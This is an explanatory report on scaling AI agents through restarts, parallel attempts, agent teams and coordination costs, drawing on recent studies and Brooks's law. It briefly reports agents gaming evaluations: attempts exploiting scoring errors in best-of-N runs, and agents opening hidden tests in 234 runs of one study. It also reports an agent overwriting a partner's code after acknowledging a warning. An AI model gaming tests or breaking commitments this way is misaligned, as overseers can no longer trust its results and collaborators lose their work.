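Restarting made the agent cost less to run because the model no longer had to process a long history at every turn. It also encouraged bigger changes. Over the first ten proposals, the median edit was 40 lines after a restart and 6 without one. In one processor run, a fresh agent tried a new way of reading data that at first slowed the program from 1,201 cycles to 1,409. After two unsuccessful attempts, it used a teammate's technique and got the program down to 1,136 cycles.

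Some of the evidence is thin. The restarted team's gain varied widely across its three runs (standard deviation 6.9 percentage points), and the controlled comparison covers only one task and one inexpensive model. Later restarts also helped less. On the rectangle task, the first restart raised the team's average score by 11.2% and the third by 1.7%. Tan and colleagues attribute this decline to scores approaching the limit of what is possible. But the basic finding, that agents stalled while large improvements were still available, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

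### Computation beyond the training range

Later models may keep improving past the point where one model's sessions plateau. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues that some recent models keep improving with far more computation per task than they used in training. Tillman calls this *compute extrapolation*. For example, an older model that used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any training task would gain nothing from a longer attempt, but a newer model with the same training limit might keep improving at a million tokens, or even a billion.

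Tillman measures from a point N, set so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training computation, because one unusually long training task would teach a model little. Two numbers describe performance beyond N. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the model's actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by extending the trend below N. If the trend predicts ten more points and the model gains four, the slope is 0.4.

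Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had almost no compute extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies do not publish how much computation their models used per task in training. For the same reason, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the agents in the forgetting experiments stalled within the range of computation used in their training or beyond it.

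The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tillman counts all the computation spent on a task, however the agent organises it, and expects better context management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. Restarts are one way to manage context. The forgetting experiments suggest that an agent whose session has stalled may still make good use of more computation if its software changes what the agent has to read.

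### Rest, handover and restarts

People recover by stopping work. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, argues that a long week causes more fatigue and leaves less time to recover before the next one. Sleep and days off reduce working time, but a rested researcher still remembers the problem and may return with a fresh view of it.

Work can continue while people rest if others take over, as the munitions factories arranged with shifts. The government's investigators found that night workers who switched to days every week or two produced as much as day workers, while permanent night workers produced much less. A machinist can take over another's lathe within minutes because the job is the same, but a researcher who inherits a half-finished project has to learn what the previous one knew, including the failed attempts that nobody wrote down.

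An agent needs no recovery time. A fresh copy lacks only what was in the session, and losing that sometimes helps. Deleting the history worked in Tan and colleagues' tasks because the best program already contained most of the useful discoveries. The history matters more in METR's typical long task. For example, when an agent debugging a complex system fixes one fault, it reveals another that makes sense only in light of what has already been tried. A copy without that knowledge may repeat the failed attempts.

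Hamilton's declining failure rates may be another reason to avoid restarts. If an agent actually becomes more reliable as it works on a task, replacing it halfway loses the added reliability. With T = 8 hours and k = 0.6, one agent completes a 16-hour task 35% of the time. If two agents each do eight hours of the task, starting at the initial failure rate, they complete it 25% of the time. If the apparent decline instead reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the handover doesn't reduce the chance of success.

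Written notes are a compromise between keeping the whole history and deleting it. A new copy may repeat old mistakes if it gets too few notes, or inherit the previous agent's caution if it gets too many. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that inherited a record of failed attempts solved far fewer tasks than agents that started clean. They also describe a rival method, Fork-and-Flush, which clears the agent's context but leaves all its files. Nobody has established how much a fresh copy should keep, and this probably depends on whether the current solution already contains what the previous agent learned.

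## Running many independent attempts at one problem

A laboratory can give the same problem to many copies of an AI agent at once, let each work alone and keep the best result. Engineers call this *best-of-N*, where N is the number of attempts. It is the simplest way to use a large supply of agents because nobody has to divide the problem or coordinate the work. Similarly, in an architectural competition, dozens of firms design the same building and the client uses one design, but at human wages so much duplicated work is rarely worth the cost.

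### The expected best of several runs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 to show how the average best score rises with more runs. A single random run averages 5.4. With two runs, the higher score is 9 in four of the ten possible pairs, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, which averages 7.1. The average best score is 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five. The second run adds 1.7 points to this average, while the fifth adds only 0.4.

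If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a general formula:

expected best of N = μ + σ · a_N, where a_N ≈ √(2 ln N) for large N

The square root comes from the shape of the bell curve. The share of scores more than u standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2). The best of N scores tends to lie near the level that only one score in N exceeds. Setting e^(−u²/2) equal to 1/N gives that level as u = √(2 ln N). This approximation is too high at practical values of N, so the table also shows the exact figures.

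| Attempts | Exact gain over the mean | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

Going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the expected best result by about one standard deviation (σ), and the next 900 attempts add only 0.7σ. Increasing the variety of attempts helps more than increasing their number. Doubling σ doubles the whole gain, while achieving the same with more agents would take more than 500 instead of ten.

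### Recognising the best attempt

Best-of-N helps only if a verifier, or a person with time to judge every attempt, can identify the best one. In the example of five runs, picking one at random gives 5.4 on average, the same as running the agent once. A person who spends fifteen minutes on each attempt needs 25 hours to check a hundred.

When there is no automatic verifier, the usual ways to choose among attempts are a majority vote and a second model trained to predict their quality. In a July review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) quotes a 2024 study of repeated sampling by Brown and colleagues. The share of problems that at least one attempt solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic verifier, voting and quality-predicting models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, and often failed to pick out a correct answer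 that was among them.

When the verifier is faulty, keeping the highest-scoring attempt also favours attempts that exploit errors in the scoring, and the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that at least one will do so. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that used known exploits on two of their tasks.

### Why copies are not independent

Many research problems are either solved or not. If each of N independent attempts has the same chance p of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows for any p above zero. Real success rates rise much more slowly. According to figures quoted by METR, AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests, solved close to none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. If the chance of success per try had been the same for every problem,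 AlphaCode would have solved practically all of them in a million tries. The chance was evidently far smaller for many problems than for others, and perhaps zero for some.

Runs of one model differ because the software picks each token partly at random. The runs do not influence each other, but they tend towards the same answers, so if one fails on a problem, the others will probably fail too.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the answers of any two agents. It is 0 if their answers are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The average of N independent measurements has variance σ²/N, but correlated measurements reduce it only to σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The *effective team size* is the number of fully independent workers that would give the same variance:

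effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, 100 agents count for 100/10.9, or about nine, independent agents. A thousand count for 9.9, and adding more never raises the total above ten, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is two.

This limit applies to votes and averages. Correlation between copies reduces the gain much less when a verifier chooses the best attempt. If a fraction ρ of the variation in scores is common to all the copies, the gain from choosing shrinks from σ · a_N to σ · √(1 − ρ) · a_N. For 100 agents, it falls only from 2.5σ to 2.4σ at ρ = 0.1. Even at ρ = 0.9 the gain is 0.8σ, though a vote would be barely more useful than one opinion. A laboratory with a good verifier can therefore use far more copies than one that has to rely on votes.

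### Debate among copies

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured effective team size in groups of up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, in which each person pulled less hard as the group grew.

The agents answered three sets of questions: 724 hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 1,017 arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard). The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's. Before revising, agents saw their teammates' answers in the debate condition, only their own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions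 in a third condition.

The table shows the results for 30 agents. Here the effective size reflects how widely the answers spread, so a team that splits evenly between two answers has an effective size of two.

| Questions | Effective size, debate | Effective size, self-correction | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 58% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.3 | 32% | 31% |
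| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 6.1 | 26% | 28% |

Debate improved individual answers. On the arithmetic problems, agents in teams of ten switched from wrong to right about 18 times as often as from right to wrong. But the teams improved just as much when each agent only reconsidered its own work, which raised accuracy on those problems from about 10% to 28%. Debate also made teams more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. All 30 agents did so on 48% of the GPQA questions after debate, compared with 35% after reconsidering their own work and 11% after reading unrelated answers.

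Much of the agreement existed before any discussion. On MMLU-Hard the correlation between first answers was already 0.97. On the arithmetic problems it started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 through debate.

Effective size can be small because the agents are all correct, since thirty agents that give the same right answer count as one. In one test, a single copy of the model answered 87% of the questions correctly, and five copies had an effective size of 1.02. The effective size of 6.1 for arithmetic overstates the benefit of extra agents, because many of the different answers were different mistakes. When answers were judged only as right or wrong, their correlation was 0.69, which gives thirty agents an effective size of 1.4.

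Mixing models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Ministral) raised the effective size after debate from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA and from 1.79 to 2.25 on the arithmetic problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a curve that implies larger gains, with a ceiling of 1.9 instead of 1.2 for very large teams on MMLU-Hard. Those larger gains are less reliable, because the effective size measured at thirty agents is well below the curve. Agents from different families still agreed with one another nearly as much (0.76) as agents from the same family (0.82).

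This evidence comes mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. The largest model with a stated size had 32 billion, and the most capable one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested only on its own. The 32-billion-parameter model gave even more uniform answers than its smaller relative, so greater ability did not make answers more varied within this range. The agents also had no tools, no verifier and nothing to investigate. Bertalanič and Fortuna report much lower correlations for human groups, between 0.02 and 0.35, but those groups were pulling ropes, shouting or mapping a crisis, so the figures are weak evidence of how similarly people would answer exam questions.

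### Ten teams of ten

Agents that can run tests can share results as well as opinions. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 12 tasks whose results a program could score. Three involved writing fast code for graphics chips. The others ranged from locating a source of groundwater pollution to attacking a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task.

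The study compared agents working alone with teams of ten that shared a forum. Teammates had separate workspaces and could post what they had tried and how it scored, but had no roles and no manager. Each task had about 100 solo runs and about ten team runs. The table shows five of the tasks, including one where teams did worse. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Average agent | Best of 100 agents | Average team | Best of ten teams |
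|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a Lean proof | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Speeding up a chip program (KDA) | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up a chip program (Kimi-Linear) | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The average gain falls to 12% without the Lean task, where the best team scored almost three times as high as the best separate agent. The advantage was smaller with only ten agents in total, when one team scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten separate agents.

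The best-of-N formula explains most of the result. On the network task, solo scores had a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82. Team scores had a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5, or 92. Choosing among ten results instead of 100 lowers the expected best score by about one standard deviation, but teamwork raised the average by more than two. The formula correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It was least accurate where scores were far from a bell curve, such as when many runs failed outright.

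A single team of 100 agents produces one result, with no others to choose from, so it can beat several independent attempts only if its average result is high enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests on four tasks, ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 every time, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the large team also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. Teammates copied one another quickly. In one run, six of eight resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas in a small team, but it can leave everyone in a large team working on the same solution.

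The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one or two runs of 100 agents per task. The large teams' forum index listed only the newest 100 titles and unread posts, while small teams saw everything, so a better forum might have helped. Ten agents was not always the best team size. On the network task, two teams of 50 achieved a perfect score.

On the network task, the only one where the study checked this, taking the better result from two separate agents worked better than running one agent for twice as long. The average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working separately for six hours each used the same computing power as one twelve-hour run, and the better of them averaged 57.6. A team of two averaged 57.4, so at this size the benefit came from having a second attempt rather than from sharing. The six-hour scores come from halfway through twelve-hour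 runs, and agents with a six-hour limit might have paced themselves differently.

On three tasks, the study replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work and collected reports, while the other agents could not communicate with each other. These managed teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager, which is one of several ways communication can cancel the benefit of a team. Because these teams also lost the forum, the result doesn't show that managers make teams worse in general.

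Stronger models may have less to gain from teams. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams did better than separate agents on three of eight tasks, about the same on three, and slightly worse on two. A model that already scores near the maximum alone has little room to improve with teammates. However, teams of the small Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at equal cost. That comparison uses the cost of chip time for Qwen but token prices for OpenAI, which may include a profit.

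### Improvements out of reach

On the KDA task, the solo agents' scores clustered just below 12, and the hundredth attempt added almost nothing to the best score. If the scores had followed a bell curve, enough attempts would eventually have reached any score.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe such limits with a simple model. Improving an algorithm is like picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. A robot is cheaper and quickly strips the lower branches, including apples that people overlooked, but it cannot reach the rest. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

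share remaining = q · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. Agent spending appears only in the first term. However large it becomes, the share 1 − q stays on the tree until people pick it.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements (q = 0.6) and find them four times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 4, r_H = 1). The table shows the share found at three budgets.

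| Budget | Agents only | People only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 39% | 53% |
| 1 | 59% | 63% | 71% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 89% |

Agents find more apples than people at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about 0.87. The best plan is to spend the first 0.38 on agents and the rest on people. This switch comes well before the agents run out of apples, because beyond 0.38 each additional unit of money yields more apples when spent on people. Doubling the number of agents makes them reach their limit sooner but doesn't raise it. In the growth equation, the crowding exponent for agents starts high and falls towards zero as the low branches empty.

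Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from a loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but that running the same agent again did not yield another week or month of progress. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to existing settings. Together they cut the time to reach a set standard by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two improvements credited to AI cut training time by about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut it by 21%.

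These examples show what AI could solve early in the year, and its abilities have grown since. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. This is consistent with a model of progress in which each more capable AI brings a burst of results, followed by a slowdown.

The weaker assumption in Cunningham and Shetty's equation is that agents' reach is fixed until then. They acknowledge that human discoveries can make new discoveries possible for agents, which the equation ignores. Results from the parallel teams suggest that agents can also do this for one another. On the KDA task, sharing test results let agents find better solutions. Eight of the ten teams scored higher than the best of 100 agents working alone, though all of them used the same model.

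A July post by METR (2026) defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent, which is 0.87 in the example above. Measuring it requires knowing what human progress costs. For the training contest, METR very roughly estimates $2,500 of human labour for each further 1% improvement. The measure no longer applies if agents do better than people at every budget, because the two curves never cross.

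### Deliberately different agents

Adding a different model might solve problems that more copies of the first model cannot. Suppose that model A gives the same answers on every run and solves 60 problems out of 100, while model B solves only 50, including 10 that A never solves. A hundred copies of A solve 60 problems. Replacing one copy with B raises the total to 70 if a verifier can pick out the correct answers. With a majority vote, the total stays at 60, because the 99 copies of A outvote B on those 10 problems.

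Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries will come from groups of AI agents that reason differently, rather than from one superior model. They expect a diverse group to search more widely and to be slower to settle on a misleading early answer. They also argue that a group can include both cautious and speculative members, a mix that is hard to achieve in a single researcher.

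The support comes from research on people and from mathematical models. For decades most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, and it proved correct. For theoretical support, Singer and Garzino Demo rely heavily on a 2004 result by Hong and Page, in which a group of varied problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals because the best ones tend to get stuck in the same places. In Hong and Page's model, every member can tell which of two solutions is better, which amounts to having a perfect verifier. The result therefore applies more readily to chip programs than to open questions, such as the cause of ulcers in 1960.

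Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that diversity should cause fewer problems for AI than for people. Human colleagues with different methods misunderstand and irritate one another, and spending years on an unlikely hypothesis can ruin a career. Agents have no careers to ruin, and a failed line of research wastes only computing power.

Developers can vary the attempts by making the choice of tokens more random, by instructing copies to take different perspectives (one as an economist and another as a political theorist, for example), or by using models with different training data or designs. Singer and Garzino Demo consider using different models the deepest source of variety, because a model usually has the same gaps in its knowledge when it criticises its work as when it produced it.

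The essay reports no experiments, and other people's experiments support it only in part. Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams became only slightly less uniform, which suggests that models from different companies differ less than the essay assumes. Wang and colleagues' results with small teams fit the second benefit better. Keeping ten groups apart prevented them from all settling on one solution, and this worked with identical copies of a model. Neither study tested different models together on one research task with a verifier, where the essay predicts the largest gain. Separating teams or changing their instructions costs almost nothing, whereas a company that wants a truly different model to work alongside its own has to train one or pay a competitor for access.

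## What coordination costs teams of people and teams of agents

Agents that each attempt a whole problem separately have almost nothing to coordinate. But many projects are too large for one person or agent, so several have to share the work. *Coordination cost* is the time and effort they spend dividing the work, communicating, avoiding duplication, keeping the parts compatible and combining the results. The best-known account of it is about human teams in the software industry of the 1960s.

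### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that was seriously late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book about the experience, he gave three reasons for the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who already understand the project, larger teams have to communicate more, and some work cannot be split among several people.

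Brooks illustrated the rule with three people who start a job that should take them four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, so seven person-months remain at the end of that month. The five people can complete only five of those in the fourth month, and the project still misses its deadline.

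On this arithmetic alone, the enlarged team would still finish more than two weeks earlier than the original three. Brooks expected other extra work to cancel that gain. The team has to divide the work again among five people, which wastes some of what they have already done, and five people have more to discuss and test. The law is therefore a judgment about how much time this extra work takes. It applies best near a deadline, since someone who joins at the start of a two-year project has plenty of time to make up for a month of training.

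### Counting the links

Each person in a team of n can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so

possible links = n(n − 1)/2

Ten people have 45 possible links and a hundred people have 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times the links. Suppose each link takes up 2% of the working week (about 50 minutes) for each of the two people it connects. In a team of n people, each person then has 1 − 0.02(n − 1) of the week left for their own work.

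| Team size | Possible links | Time left for own work | Output, in undisturbed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2% | 1.0 |

In this example, forty people produce barely more than ten. Real organisations avoid this by leaving most links unused. If 99 people report to one coordinator and never talk to each other, they need only 99 links, but at 2% of the coordinator's time each, those links would take about twice the time the coordinator has. A hierarchy spreads the load. Ten teams of ten, whose leaders also talk to one another, need 45 links inside each team and 45 among the leaders, or 495 in total, and nobody has more than 18. The disadvantage is that information passing between members of different teams has to go through two leaders, who may leave out important details.

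Modular design reduces the need to talk. The designer splits a program into parts and fixes in advance what each part will accept and return, which programmers call its *interface*. Two people who both respect the interface can then work without consulting each other. Brooks originally wanted every programmer on a project to see the inner workings of every part, but twenty years later he conceded that the computer scientist David Parnas had been right to recommend hiding them. The method depends on the interface being complete, because two people have to settle anything it leaves open, and they may not notice the gap.

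### Losses in human groups

In Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, people pulled less hard in groups than alone, although the task required no discussion. In the usually quoted figures, each member of a pair pulled with 93% of their solo force and each member of a group of eight with 49%, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four would have separately.

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner described such results with an equation in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its *process losses*. These losses can come from poor coordination, such as pulling at slightly different moments, or from reduced motivation. Ingham and colleagues (1974) separated the two by blindfolding volunteers and letting them believe that others were pulling behind them. The volunteers pulled less hard than when they knew they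 were alone, and poor coordination couldn't explain the drop because nobody else was pulling. Reduced motivation has no obvious counterpart among agents, so Ringelmann's percentages are a poor forecast of how much productivity agents lose in groups.

Economists have asked how coordination costs limit specialization. Adam Smith held that the size of the market sets the limit, since a village can't support a full-time maker of pin heads. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of combining specialists usually sets it first. In their model, output per worker in a team of n specialists is

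y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of dividing the work more finely, H is the general knowledge available and C is the cost of coordination. The best team size is the one at which an additional specialist adds as much to B as to C. For example, if B = 1 + 0.5 · ln n and C = 0.05 · (n − 1), the best size is ten. Halving the cost of coordination doubles it to twenty. Cheap, fast messages between agents should therefore favour larger teams, unless the agents gain less from specializing because each already knows most of the specialties.

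In research, team size also goes with the kind of result. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their measure of disruption looks at later works that cite a paper or its sources. If i of them cite only the paper, j cite both the paper and its sources, and k cite only the sources, then

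disruption = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they treated it as an addition to existing work. Smaller teams scored higher on average, and most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams. Large teams are still useful, since a field may need its established ideas developed, and some projects, such as building a particle accelerator, require many people. But adding people to a team may change what it discovers as well as how much, and the growth equation's single measure of knowledge, A, does not capture that difference.

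### What copying removes and what remains

Copying agents removes most of the first of Brooks's three causes, the need to train newcomers. The hundredth copy of an agent has the same training as the first and can read the project's notes within minutes, so nobody has to stop work to teach it. Each copy still has to process the notes, however. If they run to 50,000 tokens, a hundred agents process five million tokens before any of them starts work.

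The other two causes also apply to agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than one agent with the same computing budget. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the instructions and tools the same. In the main experiments, teams had up to four agents and were organised in four ways. In one, the agents never communicated and a program joined their outputs together. In the others, the agents debated as equals, worked under a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and some direct contact with each other.

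The table shows how the best and worst of the four forms changed the success rate compared with a single agent. Its data come from the version of the study with 260 combinations of model, task and team.

| Task | One agent's success | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
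| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and forms, the average change was −0.3%. The records of individual runs show why the extremes differ so much. When agents analyse a company, one can read the news, another the official filings and a third the operations reports, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A team given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

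Coordination also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, debating teams 26, teams with a coordinator 28, and teams with both debate and a coordinator 44. Because the budget was fixed, teams that took more turns had to make each one shorter. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens, whereas GPT-5 typically used at least 100,000 on software tasks that take a person an hour. An exchange of plans that uses half of a small budget might take up little of a large one, so these losses may be much smaller on long research tasks.

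In the final version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (July 2026), the best predictor of whether a team helps is how well one agent does alone. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to raise the success rate, because little room for improvement is left and the coordination overhead remains. This threshold gave the right prediction in 94% of cases on the command-line and software tasks. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and a team, not as a universal principle.

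The threshold can't fully explain when teams of agents help. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but using teams raised success by more than half on financial analysis and either made little difference or lowered success on command-line tasks. Whether the work splits into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is.

A smaller test used teams of up to nine agents. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, results were best with seven agents and got worse with larger teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams under a coordinator gained little from having more than five agents.

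### Two agents editing one program

Software is a hard test of coordination because two pieces of code that work separately can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks, each consisting of two new features for the same existing program. The features are compatible, but in about three quarters of the tasks their reference solutions change overlapping code. Two agents each get one feature and their own copy of the program. They cannot see each other's copies but can exchange messages at any time. A script then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features.

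Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features. In a smaller experiment on 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of that fall would happen even without coordination problems, because every feature has to work. Based on the success rate for pairs, this effect alone would reduce success to 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If instead each link between two agents carried the same risk of a clash, the six links in a team of four would reduce success to about 10%. The measured results lie between these projections, so the losses grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of links.

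Messaging between paired agents reduced merge conflicts, but the pairs were not significantly more successful than when Khatua and colleagues disabled messaging. Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. The conflict rate was 29% when an agent stated a plan in its first message and 52% otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still fail because they had never discussed what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but chose incompatible values for the same settings.

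Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly stated its plan and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the rest were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning and then overwrote the first agent's code.

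The models tested were from 2025, and the researchers expect better training to fix the problem, but not better instructions. The test conditions were also harsher than those human programmers usually work under, since they can usually look at a colleague's code before merging it. The success rate doesn't measure speed, and a pair working in parallel might finish sooner than one agent. *CooperBench* includes no human pairs, so it does not show whether people would have done better under the same restrictions.

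### How messages grow with the team

The link formula counts possible conversations, but teams may not hold all of them. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one type of task, each agent received part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to combine the parts. In the other, the team wrote a multi-step calculation, and each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps.

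| Agents | Possible links | Messages per run, divided specification | Messages per run, 16-step calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | not tested |
| 4 | 6 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 71.3 | 47.0 |
| 16 | 120 | not tested | 46.8 |

As teams grew, the number of messages at first rose nearly as fast as the number of links between agents, but many of these messages were first contacts made early in the run. The number of messages stopped growing between eight and sixteen agents. The larger teams mostly sent messages to everybody instead of to individual colleagues.

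Messaging the whole team at once saves agents from writing to each other separately, but it doesn't reduce the reading. Messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 per run with eight agents to 34.0 with sixteen, while messages to individuals fell from 34.6 to 12.2. If every agent reads everything addressed to it, the total number of message readings per run rises from about 120 to 520. Reading uses tokens too, so the number of tokens used for communication probably kept rising after the number of messages sent levelled off.

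Agents without work of their own added to the message traffic. The specification was divided into only four parts, so four of the eight agents in the largest teams had no part of it. These four had to ask the others for everything, and they sent 62% of the messages. The eight-agent teams still succeeded in every run shown in the table.

Shared files helped when agents would otherwise have repeated themselves. Requiring teams of eight to coordinate through files reduced the tokens they wrote by about 42% on the divided specification. On the multi-step calculation, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule increased tokens by 10%. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator had no reliable effect on success, and messages did not concentrate on that agent. The instruction gave it no control over who talked to whom, so the result is weak evidence about hierarchies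 that restrict communication.

Splitting work among agents can create problems. Teams of two and four completed an eight-step calculation in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. One agent was told to pass on the tax without rounding it, and the next was told to round every figure once at the end. In smaller teams, a single agent wrote both steps and reconciled the instructions. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. The failure came from an incomplete interface between two steps assigned to different agents. Team size alone did not cause it, since teams of sixteen completed the longer 16-step calculation in all 20 runs.

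These measurements varied between repetitions. With identical instructions, doubling the team multiplied the messages about the divided specification by 3.4 in one set of runs and by 5.4 in another. Agents in the main experiment also opened the hidden tests in 234 runs. When Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important conditions without giving agents access to the real tests, the results for files and coordinators held.

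*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026), which takes its title from Brooks's book, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents, running a version of Kimi K2, on building eight web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. Suppose the job itself takes a tokens and communication among n agents takes c·n² tokens. The total, a + c·n², rises with every added agent, but tokens per agent, a/n + c·n, fall until n = √(a/c) because more agents share the same job.

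The measured totals rose with every increase in team size, so one agent was cheapest. Larger teams could still have been worth the money if they produced better applications or finished sooner, but the experiment did not measure quality at each team size.

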